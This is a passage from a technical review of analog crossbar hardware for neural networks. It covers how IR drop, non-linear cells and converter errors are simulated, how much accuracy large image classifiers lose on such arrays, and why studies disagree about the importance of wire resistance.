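IR drop is also non-linear in a looser sense. Luquin and colleagues plot the actual outputs against the correct ones, fit a straight line and measure the scatter around it. IR drop produces scatter because some rows lose more than others, so two inputs with the same correct output can give different currents. For example, the inputs in the first two rows of the table for the two-cell column should both give 2.00 µA, but they give 1.53 and 1.68 µA. A fixed matrix can produce this scatter too, so the scatter is not evidence against one.

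### Simulating a fixed matrix

RxNN's single matrix per array is valid when the cells obey Ohm's law and the rows stay connected. In the comparison described earlier, RxNN came much closer to circuit simulation than MNSIM did. Jain and colleagues say MNSIM deviated more because its estimate does not depend on the inputs, the stored weights or the position of the column.

The comparison does not cover non-linear cells, which RxNN's matrix cannot represent. To model them, a simulator has to find the circuit's operating point anew for each input. The operating point is the set of voltages and currents that satisfies every cell's current-voltage law and both of Kirchhoff's laws.

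Simulating data-dependent errors in a large classifier takes a lot of computation because each array product has its own operating point. In the hardware-aware training study, ResNet-50 uses 149 arrays of 512×512 cells and needs about 74,000 array products per image. The 50,000 test images would therefore require about 3.7 billion operating points, whereas a fixed-matrix model needs only 149 matrices.

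To find an operating point, general circuit simulators such as SPICE approximate each non-linear device as linear near the current guess, solve the resulting linear circuit, and use the solution as the next guess. The equations change at every step, so the simulator has to factorize a large matrix each time. Alizadeh, Chaffey and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Nonlinear Resistive Networks using a Behavioral Splitting*, avoid most of that work by separating the devices from the wiring.

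The method alternates between two steps. One step solves a small equation for each device, adjusting its voltage and current to satisfy that device's law. The other uses a single linear calculation to move all the voltages and currents to values that satisfy Kirchhoff's laws. Because the wiring never changes, the simulator factorizes the matrix for this calculation once and reuses it. If the current through each device never falls as its voltage rises, as with the hyperbolic sine described earlier, the method reaches an operating point whenever one exists. Each solution takes less computation, but the circuit must still be solved separately for every new input.

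### GENIEx: learning the error from examples

Chakraborty and colleagues train a neural network to imitate the circuit, so they don't have to solve the circuit during the test. They get the training examples by simulating many arrays in HSPICE with different voltages and conductances.

For an N×N array, the network takes the N input voltages and all N² conductances as its inputs, and has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and N outputs. It predicts the ratio of the ideal to the actual current. The simulator computes the ideal current in the ordinary way and divides it by this ratio to get the actual current. If the ideal current is 10 µA and the network predicts 1.25, the actual current is 8 µA. Predicting the currents directly would be harder, because a current is a product of voltage and conductance, and a neural network, which adds up weighted inputs, has difficulty learning to multiply two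 of its inputs.

The training examples have to resemble the inputs and conductances the arrays will have in use. Bit slicing leaves many of these at zero, so Chakraborty and colleagues included examples with different proportions of zeros. They covered arrays of 16, 32 and 64 rows, cells with a lowest resistance of 50, 100 or 300 kilohms, and on/off ratios of 2, 6 and 10. The wire resistance was 2.5 ohms per cell.

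A network for a 64×64 array has 4,160 inputs and about 2.1 million weights, roughly 500 times the number of cells in the array. The conductances stay the same from one input vector to the next, so a simulator could calculate their contribution to the hidden layer once. Each input vector would then need about 64,000 multiplications, 16 times as many as with a fixed matrix.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared how well GENIEx and a baseline model predicted the relative shortfall of the output current, using HSPICE as the reference. The baseline includes only the resistances of the drivers, wires and sensing circuits. GENIEx had a root-mean-square error of 0.25 when the largest input was 0.25 V and 0.7 when it was 0.5 V. These are probably percentage points, though they do not state the unit. The baseline's errors were 7 and about 12.8 times as large, or roughly 1.8 and 9. The gap widens with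 voltage, as expected if non-linear cells and transistors cause it.

They then ran whole classifiers with each model. The arrays were 64×64, with 4-bit slices of both inputs and weights and 14-bit ADCs. They used ResNet-20 for CIFAR-100, which reaches 69.6% in digital arithmetic, and ResNet-18 for a subset of 7,680 ImageNet images, where it reaches 76.0%. The table gives the accuracy lost to the arrays, in percentage points. The resistor-only figures are the GENIEx losses plus the reported overestimates.

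| Test | Loss with GENIEx | Loss with resistors only | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 16-bit network | 12.5 | 24.8 | 12.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 8-bit network | 29.6 | 33.6 | 4.0 |
| ImageNet, 16-bit network | 4.5 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 8-bit network | 17.7 | 24.2 | 6.5 |

For the 16-bit networks, the resistor-only model roughly doubled the predicted loss. Raising the largest input to 0.5 V hardly changed the overestimate on CIFAR-100, which was 11.6 points at that voltage.

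The resistor-only model overstates the loss because it leaves out the extra current of non-linear cells, which offsets part of the IR drop.

A test of bit slicing supports this explanation. The CIFAR-100 network lost 12.5 points of accuracy with 4-bit slices. It came close to its ideal accuracy with 2-bit or 1-bit slices, but did slightly worse with 1-bit than with 2-bit. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that 1-bit slices leave so many zeros in the array that IR drop almost vanishes. Too little then remains to offset the non-linearity, and the output currents can exceed their ideal values.

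It is unclear how far the result applies to other hardware. If the circuit programs its cells at the full read voltage, non-linearity adds to IR drop, as described earlier, and a resistor-only model would understate the loss. GENIEx also leaves out random cell errors, and Chakraborty and colleagues compared it only with circuit simulations, not with a chip.

If IR drop is small, the choice between models matters less. Karfakis and Gupta found that adding IR drop changed their method's accuracy with ViT-B/16 by less than 0.4 points, even at twice the default wire resistance.

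### Treating every error as random

Guo and colleagues do the opposite of GENIEx and convert every error into random noise on the weights. They spread the rounding error of an ADC evenly over the cells of its column, scale each cell's share by its place value, and add the variances of the cell errors and of weight rounding. Ordinary software then runs the network once with noisy weights, without simulating slices and tiles.

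In the best case, their estimates came within 0.29 percentage points of those from a simulator that works through every slice and tile. They took as little as about a hundredth of the time. The tests used small language models and image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

This works even though ADC rounding, strictly speaking, depends on the input. Rounding errors are small and numerous and have no common direction, so they look like noise over a whole network. Guo and colleagues also allow for an interaction between errors, since an ADC with coarse steps rounds away small cell errors. In their ResNet-18 example, cell variation reduced accuracy by 0.35 points with 8-bit ADCs and 0.23 points with 4-bit ADCs, although the network with 4-bit ADCs was about 3 points less accurate overall.

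Their formulas have no term for wire resistance. Adding one would be difficult because IR drop shifts most cells in the same direction, and zero-mean noise cannot represent a loss that most cells share.

### Why the difference matters for calibration and training

A fixed-matrix error can in principle be removed in advance. In the two-cell circuit with idle rows at the common voltage, each 10 µS cell has an effective conductance of 8.33 µS. Programming both cells to 12.5 µS raises this to exactly 10 µS for every input, because 12.5 / (1 + 0.01 × 25) = 10, where 0.01 is R in megohms.

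If the circuit disconnects idle rows, no single conductance setting works for all inputs. To act like 10 µS, a cell must be set to 11.1 µS when only its row is active and 12.5 µS when both rows are active. A compromise of 11.75 µS makes the output about 5% too high in the first case and 5% too low in the second.

Digital logic often multiplies each column's output by one scale factor, but this may not correct the error even when the matrix is fixed. In the two-cell column with 7.63 and 8.40 µS, a factor of 1.25 makes the output right when both rows are active, but leaves it about 5% too low when only the far row is active and about 5% too high when only the near row is. Correcting both errors requires changing the individual weights.

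For training, the simulated errors in the forward pass need to resemble the real ones. The usual method adds random noise to the weights. Joksas and colleagues argue that this cannot represent a non-linear cell, since no single conductance describes it. With non-linear cells, the way a weight is stored also matters. A differential pair of 1 and 2 millisiemens is equivalent to one of 3 and 4 when errors preserve linearity, but the two pairs can give different outputs when the cells are non-linear.

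One training method replaces each product of input and weight in the forward pass with a non-linear function fitted to measured silicon-oxide cells. The fit is poor for cells with high resistance, which vary a lot, so the function also has random parameters. On handwritten digits, simulated networks with such cells had a median error rate of 41.6% after ordinary training and 9.1% after training with the non-linear function. A digital network of the same size reached 4.6%. On CIFAR-10, with only the last, fully connected layers in analog hardware, the error rate fell from 43.0% to 18.9%. The comparison is with training that ignored the hardware, so it does not show how much of the improvement noise injection alone would have achieved.

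Luquin and colleagues trained two language models with random noise on the weights. The training protected them against read noise and ADC rounding, but much less against IR drop, and they give the non-linearity of IR drop as a reason. In their own column model, however, IR drop passes the superposition test. It weakens most of a column's cells at once, with the largest effect on the far cells, while the training noise was independent from cell to cell and averaged zero. This difference may instead explain the weaker protection, because the networks had not been trained on a systematic loss. One scale factor and one shift per column, fixed before the test, made the trained networks much more resilient to IR drop, which fits this explanation.

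## Accuracy lost by large image classifiers

Hardware errors that barely affect a digit recognizer can make a photograph classifier lose a third of its correct answers. Most of the evidence comes from simulations that place the weights of a digitally trained network on imperfect arrays and make no corrections afterwards.

### RxNN's nine networks

Before 2018, most studies of crossbar accuracy used small networks and simple images such as MNIST digits. Jain and colleagues built RxNN to test large networks. They simulated six networks on ImageNet (AlexNet, OverFeat, NiN, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50), two on CIFAR-10, and the small network LeNet on MNIST. The cells, DACs and ADCs had 6 bits, and each cell's conductance deviated at random by about 5%. The arrays were 16×16, 32×32 or 64×64.

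With 64×64 arrays, the six ImageNet networks lost between 9.6 and 32 points. The table compares three of them with two small networks.

| Network | Images | Layers with weights | Connections | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 4 | 0.5 million | 0.05 |
| ConvNet | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 10 million | 2.2 |
| OverFeat | ImageNet | 8 | 2.6 billion | 27.8 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 16 | 15.5 billion | 25.6 |
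| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 54 | 5.1 billion | 32 |

A connection is one use of a weight, so the fourth column is roughly the number of multiplications per image. On full test sets, LeNet would misclassify five more of the 10,000 digits, and ResNet-50 would misclassify 16,000 more of the 50,000 photographs.

Jain and colleagues give the losses as percentages, most likely meaning percentage points. If they meant percentages of the baseline accuracy, a 32% loss from a baseline of 70% would be about 22 points, still about ten times the loss of the small CIFAR-10 network.

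The baseline is an ideal crossbar, with the same 6-bit cells and converters but no other errors. Rounding to 6 bits also reduces accuracy. Jain and colleagues saw a significant drop between the original floating-point networks and the ideal crossbar, so the total loss is larger than the table shows.

RxNN's cells have an on/off ratio of only seven, so cells that store zero add noticeably to the IR drop and the random error.

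### Array size and energy

Every ImageNet network lost more accuracy as the arrays grew from 16 to 32 to 64 rows. One reason is that longer columns lose a larger share of their current. With RxNN's wires, the formula for a fully driven column gives a loss of 0.2% at 16 rows, 0.8% at 32 and 3.2% at 64. Longer rows also put a heavier load on the DACs.

Larger arrays generally use less energy because they need fewer conversions, and the converters consume most of the energy. A matrix of 512×512 weights fills 1,024 arrays of 16×16 or 64 arrays of 64×64. With one conversion per column, each product takes 16,384 conversions on the small arrays and 4,096 on the large ones. However, 32×32 arrays were more efficient than 64×64 arrays for LeNet and ConvNet, because these networks' matrices are too small to fill a 64×64 array and the unused rows and columns still consume energy.

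Jain and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and energy, but the trade-off depends on the cells and on how they store weights. Xiao and colleagues simulated ResNet-50 on flash cells in differential pairs, with columns limited to either 144 or 1,152 rows. The network's accuracy on their 1,000 images was 73.6% with the short columns and 74.0% with the long ones, a difference well within the spread between runs. The long columns used 8.4 femtojoules per operation and the short ones 43.3. These simulations left out wire resistance, which Xiao and colleagues had found harmless for these cells and wires.

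### Uncorrected networks in 2026

Newer networks can lose even more accuracy. In November 2026, Karfakis and Gupta simulated ViT-B/16 on ReRAM arrays with 512×512 cells, a single weight scale and 6-bit ADCs that shared one range. One day after programming, its accuracy had fallen from 84.5% to 37.4%, a loss of 47 points. Karfakis and Gupta's correction method recovers most of the loss, but the uncorrected figure is the one to compare with RxNN's.

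The ADCs were probably not the main cause of the accuracy loss. On phase-change cells, the same network scored 4.0% with 4-bit ADCs, 44.1% with 6-bit ADCs and 44.4% with 8-bit ADCs. The ADCs limited accuracy at 4 bits, but the cells were the limit from 6 bits upwards.

Karfakis and Gupta describe the cells' errors by an effective precision. This is the number of bits b at which ordinary rounding would cause an error as large as the cells do:

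b = log₂(2w_max / (√12 × σ))

where w_max is the largest weight on the array and σ is the typical error of a weight. For their ReRAM, b is 5.2 bits one second after programming, 4.1 bits after a day and 4.0 bits after five days. In terms of σ, the error grows from 1.6% of the largest weight to 3.3% within a day and then changes little.

The ReRAM arrays subtract the current of a reference column, which is a form of offset storage. The largest weight spans only half of the conductance range, so an error of 3.3% of that weight is about 1.6% of the range. This is close to the 1.25% error at which the accuracy of ResNet-50 with offset storage fell almost to zero in simulations by Xiao and colleagues. The relaxation of 0.7% that Falcone and colleagues measured is smaller because it covers only the first ten minutes and does not include the reference column's own error.

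Accuracy falls steeply once the errors reach this size. With 8-bit ADCs, uncorrected ViT-B/16 scored 24.8% five days after programming. When Karfakis and Gupta halved all the cell noise, the uncorrected network came close to its digital accuracy. A factor of two in cell noise can thus determine whether a network is usable, so any figure for the accuracy loss depends heavily on the assumed hardware.

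Accuracy also depends on the choice of reference. Some designs omit the reference column and subtract a fixed number, which does not relax along with the other cells as a reference column does. With a fixed reference, uncorrected ViT-B/16 had 0.1% accuracy after five days, which is chance level for 1,000 categories.

Karfakis and Gupta also tested two convolutional networks with 8-bit ADCs, one day after programming. They copied the milder conditions of an earlier study of hardware-aware training, in which, for example, each column has its own weight scale. The table gives averages over three runs with different random errors, plus or minus one standard deviation. The losses are calculated from assumed digital accuracies of 76.1% for ResNet-50 and 69.8% for ResNet-18.

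| Network | Cells | Uncorrected accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Phase-change | 61.3% ± 3.1 | 14.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ReRAM | 58.1% ± 1.9 | 18.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Phase-change | 56.1% ± 0.8 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-18 | ReRAM | 44.9% ± 3.3 | 24.9 |

The ReRAM here is a different type from the one in the ViT-B/16 test, and its error model is based on cells from a chip presented in 2022.

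### One network, four losses

Three groups have now published uncorrected results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Simulation | Cells | Largest array | Converters | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Magnetic, on/off ratio 7 | 64 rows | 6-bit | 32 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Flash, on/off ratio 10,000 | 1,152 rows | 8-bit | 2.2 |
| Karfakis and Gupta | Phase-change | 512 rows | 8-bit | 14.8 |
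| Karfakis and Gupta | ReRAM | 512 rows | 8-bit | 18.0 |

The smallest arrays had the largest loss, so array size cannot explain the differences between the studies. The studies simulated different errors. Jain and colleagues included wire resistance and overloaded DACs but no drift. Karfakis and Gupta included a day of drift, read noise and the voltage drop along the wires. Xiao and colleagues included programming errors and ADC rounding, but no read noise, drift or wire resistance, so their loss of 2.2 points applies to a freshly programmed array under good conditions.

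Xiao and colleagues attribute the advantage of their flash cells over phase-change memory mainly to the flash cells' errors shrinking with the current. They contrast their result with a study of phase-change memory by Joshi and colleagues, in which the similar network ResNet-34 lost nearly 8 points of accuracy without retraining.

The baselines also differ. Jain and colleagues measured the loss relative to an ideal 6-bit crossbar, while the other two groups measured it relative to a digital network. If all three had used a digital baseline, the gap between the first and second rows of the table would be even wider.

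### Why large classifiers lose more

Xiao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between datasets. Their ImageNet network was far more sensitive than their CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks to the same cell errors. But each dataset had its own network, so the images, the depth and the matrix sizes all changed together, and the experiment does not show why the ImageNet network was more sensitive.

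Hong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Memristor-based adaptive analog-to-digital conversion for efficient and accurate compute-in-memory*, found a similar contrast with a different error. They designed an ADC whose thresholds depend on the conductances of programmable cells, so variation between the cells shifts the thresholds. They built and measured an array of 64 such cells, then simulated the ADC in two classifiers with 1% variation.

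| ADC resolution | VGG8 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 88.9% to 88.4% | 30.7% to 24.1% |
| 5 bits | 90.2% to 89.6% | 61.4% to 51.3% |

The same variation lowered the small network's accuracy by about half a point and the large network's by 7 to 10 points. At 6 bits, ResNet-18 still lost 8.5 points. Here too, both the network and the images differed.

Jain and colleagues point to the number of layers as a cause of accuracy loss. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so errors accumulate through the network. If every layer added an independent error of 2% and passed on the earlier ones unchanged, the total would be 2% × √5, or 4.5%, after 5 layers and 2% × √54, or 14.7%, after 54. In their CIFAR-10 network, Jain and colleagues found more distortion in the output of the third convolutional layer than in that of the first.

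The greater error tolerance of the 4-bit ResNet-50, which rounds coarsely between layers, fits this explanation.

Depth alone is a poor predictor of accuracy loss. OverFeat has half as many layers as VGG-16 but lost 2.2 points more accuracy. In the simulations of Karfakis and Gupta, ResNet-18 lost 7 points more than the much deeper ResNet-50 on ReRAM. On phase-change cells, the two lost about the same, given the spread between runs. ResNet-50 has more weights, and a larger network may have enough redundancy to make up for its extra layers.

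Hardware errors make a correct classification wrong only when they cause a wrong label to score higher than the right one, and ImageNet has 999 wrong labels where CIFAR-10 has 9. Suppose the right label leads every other label by 4 units, and hardware errors add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit to every score. At least one wrong label then scores higher than the right one in about 1.7% of images with 9 wrong labels, and in about 24% with 999.

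The example exaggerates the effect, because most of the 999 wrong labels are nowhere near the right one for any given photograph. The number of close alternatives is what matters, and ImageNet has many, such as similar breeds of dog. The telegraph-noise study by Du and colleagues supports this idea, since it linked larger accuracy losses to small gaps between the two highest scores. But the study did not vary the number of categories alone, so the effect of that number remains a conjecture.

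**Long sums.** ImageNet networks have larger matrices, so each output adds up the errors of more cells. The random error of a column grows with the square root of its length, but the useful signal does too if the weights have random signs. For constant cell errors, the ratio between the two is then

signal / error = w_rms / σ

where w_rms is the typical size of a weight and σ is the error of a cell, both as fractions of the largest weight. The column's length cancels out. By this formula, a long column is worse than a short one only if its typical weight is smaller compared with the largest.

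This may be why VGG-19, which has a very long layer, tolerated constant errors poorly. It tolerated proportional errors best, so neither long columns nor many weights alone make a network fragile.

A shared error grows faster than the signal in a long column, but it may do little harm if it scales all of a layer's outputs by the same factor.

Of these explanations, the one about margins probably best accounts for the gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ConvNet and OverFeat differ by only three layers, yet their accuracy losses in RxNN differ by more than 25 points. However, their connection counts differ by a factor of 260, so matrix size could also contribute.

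### Accuracies measured on chips

A simulation may omit some of a chip's errors because it includes only those its builders put in. Several research groups have run whole networks on analog chips, but the classifiers were small.

In 2023, IBM presented a phase-change chip with 64 cores, each with its own array and converters. IBM Research reports an accuracy of 92.81% on CIFAR-10, which it believed was the highest at the time for any chip of similar technology. The chip itself computed all the matrix products and the non-linear functions between them, and its accuracy was close to that of the network in software. *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age* reports that a second network, which writes captions for photographs, used all 64 cores and scored the same as its software version. Analog hardware can therefore run a complete network with almost no loss of accuracy if the network suits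 the hardware.

Karfakis and Gupta simulated ResNets on ImageNet with an error model based on the cells of a 2022 ReRAM chip. ResNet-50 lost 18 points of accuracy and ResNet-18 lost 25. The chip itself reached 85.7% on CIFAR-10 with 4-bit weights, which its designers report is comparable to software, after they adjusted everything from the cells to the algorithms together. The two results do not conflict, because the ImageNet networks had no such adjustment and faced a much harder test. But a chip's good CIFAR-10 score is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on ImageNet.

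SK hynix and TetraMem have built a ReRAM-type chip on an older 65-nanometre process. It uses two programmed subarrays to compensate for programming errors. Tom's Hardware reports an end-to-end accuracy of 80.36%, the same as a 4-bit software model. This match means that the analog hardware added no loss, but the network may already have lost accuracy when its designers rounded it to 4 bits.

Size is one obstacle to running ImageNet classifiers on such chips. In the hardware-aware training study, ResNet-50 needed 149 arrays of 512×512 cells, more than twice the number of cores on IBM's chip. ViT-B/16 has 86 million weights and would need at least 328 such arrays, even if its matrices filled them completely and each weight took only one cell.

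Researchers measure a few cells and simulate the rest. Xiao and colleagues measured groups of 64 flash cells on arrays made in a 40-nanometre process, fitted a curve to the errors and drew the errors of all the simulated cells from it. Their 74.3% for ResNet-50 is the accuracy of a simulated machine with realistic programming errors. Karfakis and Gupta's ViT-B/16 result uses the ReRAM measurements of Falcone and colleagues, whose programming tests used 32 cells. A fit to so few cells describes typical behavior well enough but provides little information about rare defects, and a large classifier would use tens of millions of cells.

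Some tests put even less of the network on analog cells. *A Dual‐Programmable 2M NOR Flash Architecture for Energy‐Efficient In‐Memory Computing* (2026) uses measured currents from flash cells to simulate classifiers for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but only one fully connected layer runs on the simulated flash array. For CIFAR-10, software computes the convolutional layers. Those layers do most of the arithmetic in a classifier, and their errors would affect every later layer, so such a test gives little evidence about a fully analog network.

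*A memristor-based energy-efficient compressed sensing accelerator with hardware–software co-optimization for edge computing* (2025) reports 94.2% accuracy in an ImageNet classification task for a memristor (ReRAM) chip. The chip has only 128 kilobits of memory, and ResNet-50 has about 195 times as many weights as that memory has bits. The chip is designed for compressed sensing, which records an image from fewer measurements than usual and then reconstructs it. The figure therefore probably describes how well a separate classifier recognized the reconstructed images. It is also well above the 76% to 85% that ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 reach in digital arithmetic, so it may refer to top-5 accuracy or to a smaller set of categories.

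## Why studies disagree about IR drop

In 2025, Luquin and colleagues at IBM ranked IR drop as the largest circuit error in their analog tile. In November 2026, Karfakis and Gupta at the University of California, Los Angeles, called it negligible in their tests. Both groups simulated transformers on phase-change arrays with 512 rows, using IBM's simulation toolkit, aihwkit.

Luquin and colleagues tested two language models, BERT and ALBERT, on QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Guessing scores 50%. They multiplied the resistance of the column wires by factors from 0 to 10. Accuracy fell quickly towards 50% as the resistance rose, and ALBERT lost a good deal of accuracy even at modest levels.

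Karfakis and Gupta multiplied the toolkit's default resistance by 1, 1.5 and 2 and tested the image classifier ViT-B/16. With their correction method, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of its value without IR drop, whether the ADCs had 4, 6 or 8 bits. The uncorrected network's accuracy also barely changed. With 6-bit ADCs, it was 44.1% without IR drop and 45.2% at double the resistance. The small gain is probably random variation between simulated arrays.

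Two other groups take intermediate positions. Xiao and colleagues found that the effect of IR drop depends on how the array stores negative weights. Krestinskaya, Fouda and colleagues (2026), in *In-Memory Computing Accelerators*, wrote that random variation between readings harms accuracy more than IR drop does.

### The assumptions side by side

The first row of the table gives rG from the earlier formulas, the dimensionless product of the wire resistance per cell and the highest conductance.

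| | Luquin and colleagues | Karfakis and Gupta | Xiao and colleagues | Krestinskaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire resistance × highest conductance | Taken from the chip layout | 0.00000875 at the default wire | Varied, harmless up to 0.00001 with pairs | 0.00000175 if the toolkit's defaults apply |
| Rows | 512 | 512 | Up to 1,152 | Up to 512 |
| Average conductance, share of highest | Not stated | About 9% (estimate) | 1.95% with pairs, about 50% with an offset | Not stated |
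| Where opposite currents cancel | In the column wire | In cell pairs | Between two column wires, or nowhere with an offset | Not stated |
| Inputs | Pulse length, 7 bits plus sign | 8-bit DAC | One bit at a time | 8-bit DAC |
| ADC | Counter with about 760 steps each way | 4, 6 or 8 bits | None in this test | 8 bits |
| Network | BERT and ALBERT, QNLI | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ResNet-50, 500 ImageNet images | Four classifiers, small images |

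The 9% estimate for Karfakis and Gupta follows from their method, which mixes a layer's weights before storing them. Each stored weight is a sum of many original ones, so the stored weights roughly follow a bell curve. The largest of the 262,144 values on an array is about 4.6 times the standard deviation, so the average weight is about 17% of the largest in magnitude. One cell of each pair is nearly off, which brings the average over all cells to about 9%.

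This mixing should make IR drop worse because it reduces the ratio of peak to typical weights in ViT-B/16 by a factor of 2.5. Every array can then use more of its conductance range, and therefore draws more current.

### The toolkit's default wire

aihwkit's defaults are a wire resistance of 0.35 ohms per cell and a maximum cell conductance of 5 µS, so each cell's length of wire has about 571,000 times the conductance of a cell at its maximum. The documentation gives that maximum as "5mS", but the formula beside it uses 0.000005 siemens, which is 5 µS.

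The toolkit also leaves IR drop off by default. Karfakis and Gupta use the default for every setting they do not list, so their main ViT-B/16 results probably do not include IR drop, and their evidence that it can be ignored comes from the separate test described above.

That test used a maximum conductance of 25 µS, so with 0.35 ohms of wire the ratio falls to about 114,000. The toolkit's fast IR-drop formula is less accurate this far from the default ratio, but it overstates the loss. For a column with every cell fully on, it gives a loss of 47%, compared with 40% from the exact solution. The formula's error therefore cannot explain why Karfakis and Gupta saw so little loss.

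Their set-up can also be read another way. If they raised the conductance and left the ratio at 571,000, the simulated wire had a resistance of only 0.07 ohms per cell, and all the losses calculated for them below would be five times too high.

### How much current the wires take

The earlier first-order formula gives a column's loss as rGM²/3 for M rows with every cell fully on. Real columns connect far less conductance to the wire, so the losses in the last column of the next table are calculated from the average conductance instead. The loss listed for offset storage is above 100% because the first-order formula fails there; the exact solution gives 62%.

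| Case | rG | Rows | All cells on, first order | All cells on, exact | Average conductance, first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luquin and colleagues | Unknown | 512 | Unknown | Unknown | About 5% (inferred) |
| Karfakis and Gupta | 0.00000875 | 512 | 76% | 40% | About 7% |
| Xiao and colleagues, pairs | 0.00001 | 1,152 | 442% | 73% | 8.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues, offset | 0.00001 | 1,152 | 442% | 73% | 221% |
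| Jain and colleagues | 0.000023 | 64 | 3.2% | 3.1% | Below 3.2% |

Luquin and colleagues do not give their wire resistance in ohms, but their 2.31% error for IR drop alone is enough to estimate the loss. That error includes only the scatter, not the average loss. To first order, a row k places from the foot of the column loses the fraction rg(kM − k²/2), where g is the average conductance that each row connects to the wire. Over the column, this fraction has a mean of rgM²/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.15 × rgM². With random weights and inputs, the scatter in the output equals that standard deviation, so the average loss is about 2.2 times the scatter, or 5%.

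So the three groups that store weights in pairs worked with similar losses, between 5 and 9%. Karfakis and Gupta's measurement is consistent with this. In their worst layer, IR drop caused an error of about 4% of the typical output, including the average loss. The same measure gives about 5.7% for the tile of Luquin and colleagues. The two groups largely agree about the size of the error but disagree about its consequences.

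The cancellation of currents explains little of the disagreement. Luquin and colleagues subtract positive and negative currents inside the column wire, which lowers the voltage drop in volts. But take two cells that meet at the end of a wire of resistance R, one driven at +V and the other at −V. The output is

V(G₊ − G₋) / (1 + R(G₊ + G₋))

The fraction of the signal lost to IR drop depends on the sum of the two conductances, not their difference, so the subtraction shrinks the signal and the drop together.

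RxNN's accuracy losses, up to 32 points with 64 rows, cannot be attributed to the wires alone. At that size, the wires reduce a column's current by at most 3.2%, and the losses also include the effects of random cell variation and input converter error, which dominates in small arrays.

### Pairs against offset storage

Xiao and colleagues varied rG for ResNet-50 in arrays with up to 1,152 rows. With differential pairs, the loss of accuracy was negligible up to 0.00001. With offset storage, the network was more than a hundred times as sensitive. They give three reasons:

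- Offset storage raises the average conductance, so the wires carry more current and drop more voltage.
- The same drop in voltage removes more current from a cell with a high conductance.
- In a pair, both column wires lose current, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the error. With offset storage, digital logic subtracts an exact number, and nothing cancels.

The first two reasons alone can produce a difference of more than a hundredfold. The average conductance is about 26 times higher with offset storage (50% versus 1.95%). Both the voltage drop and the current lost per volt of drop grow by that factor, so the error current is about 660 times as large.

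An example shows the effect of the third. Suppose the useful output is 2 µA. In a pair, the output is the difference between the currents in two wires, which might carry 8 and 6 µA. If each loses 2%, the errors are 0.16 and 0.12 µA, and the output is wrong by 0.04 µA, or 2%. With offset storage, one wire might carry 100 µA, from which digital logic later subtracts 98. A 2% loss is then 2 µA, which reduces the output to zero.

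The way the inputs were applied also reduced IR drop in the pairs. Xiao and colleagues apply one bit at a time and connect a cell only while its input bit is 1. The higher bits are mostly zero because most values in the network are small. The lowest bit activates the most rows and causes the largest errors, but it has the least weight when digital logic combines the bits. Even for that bit, the average current at the foot of a 1,152-row column was only a few times the highest current of a single cell. If a column connects the equivalent of K fully-on cells, its first-order loss is rG × K × M/3. With K = 5, that is 1.9%, well below the 8.6% in the table.

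Slicing the weights made the pairs slightly more sensitive to IR drop. A slice holding the lower four bits of a weight is not mostly zero, so its cells conduct more and its columns lose more voltage.

Real hardware can meet a limit of 0.00001, which corresponds to 1 ohm of wire per cell for a cell of 100 kilohms. In the 40-nanometre process that Xiao and colleagues used, the flash cells had a ratio of about 0.00001, so the wire has roughly 0.6 ohms per cell. Chen and Indiveri estimate 2.5 ohms per cell for a 22-nanometre process, so the most conductive cell would need a resistance of at least 250 kilohms to meet the limit. However, the test has a coarse resolution, because it used 500 images and one percentage point is five images.

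### Errors that hide IR drop

Luquin and colleagues compared IR drop with the errors of transistors, amplifiers and converters. The only cell error they included was read noise. They programmed the cells days before measuring them to keep drift out of the data, and they did not model programming error.

Karfakis and Gupta include both cell errors and IR drop. One day after programming, their phase-change cells have an effective precision of 4.27 bits, meaning a weight's typical error is 3.0% of the largest weight. The typical weight after mixing is about 22% of the largest, so the cell errors amount to roughly 14% of a layer's output. If the two errors were independent, a 4% error from IR drop would raise the total from 14% to only 14.6%.

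With 4-bit ADCs, rounding is a second large source of error. The step between levels is about half the typical output, so the rounding error is 0.5/√12, or 14%. Together, cell errors and rounding come to about 20%, and IR drop raises this total by less than half a percentage point.

IR drop isn't random, so this sum is only a rough guide. The largest part of IR drop shrinks all the outputs of a column by a similar factor, which often does less harm than random errors of the same size.

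When Luquin and colleagues raised only the wire resistance, they left out cell noise and used an ADC that rounded finely, so IR drop was the main error by design. They also made the IR drop much larger. If the average loss at normal resistance is 5%, the exact solution gives a loss of 32% at ten times that resistance. The loss also varies more between rows, and even after a perfect rescaling of the column, the remaining scatter would be about 20% of the output. That is as much as all the errors in Karfakis and Gupta's 4-bit test combined, so an uncorrected network unsurprisingly fails.

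Both results can therefore be correct. IR drop is the largest error in a well-designed phase-change circuit when the cells hold their values well, but it is negligible next to the other errors when the cells don't. If engineers reduce programming error and drift, IR drop will make up a larger share of the remaining error.

### A design search that kept its tall arrays

Krestinskaya and colleagues simulated accuracy with IR drop, random variation of ReRAM cells, 8-bit converters and 1% output noise together, and did not test IR drop on its own. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for one chip design that runs four networks well. The search minimized energy × delay × chip area, divided by the product of the four accuracies.

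A second search, which ignored accuracy, arrived at almost the same design. Krestinskaya and colleagues attribute this to IR drop being small relative to cycle-to-cycle noise. IR drop depends mainly on array size, while cycle-to-cycle noise does not, so if IR drop mattered, the search that rewarded accuracy should have chosen smaller arrays.

The score gives accuracy little weight, though. If tall arrays made each network lose 5% of its correct answers, the product of the four accuracies would fall by 19%. The algorithm would still choose tall arrays if they cut energy × delay × area by more than 19%. In the group's other ReRAM searches, the algorithm often chose 512 rows, the tallest option.

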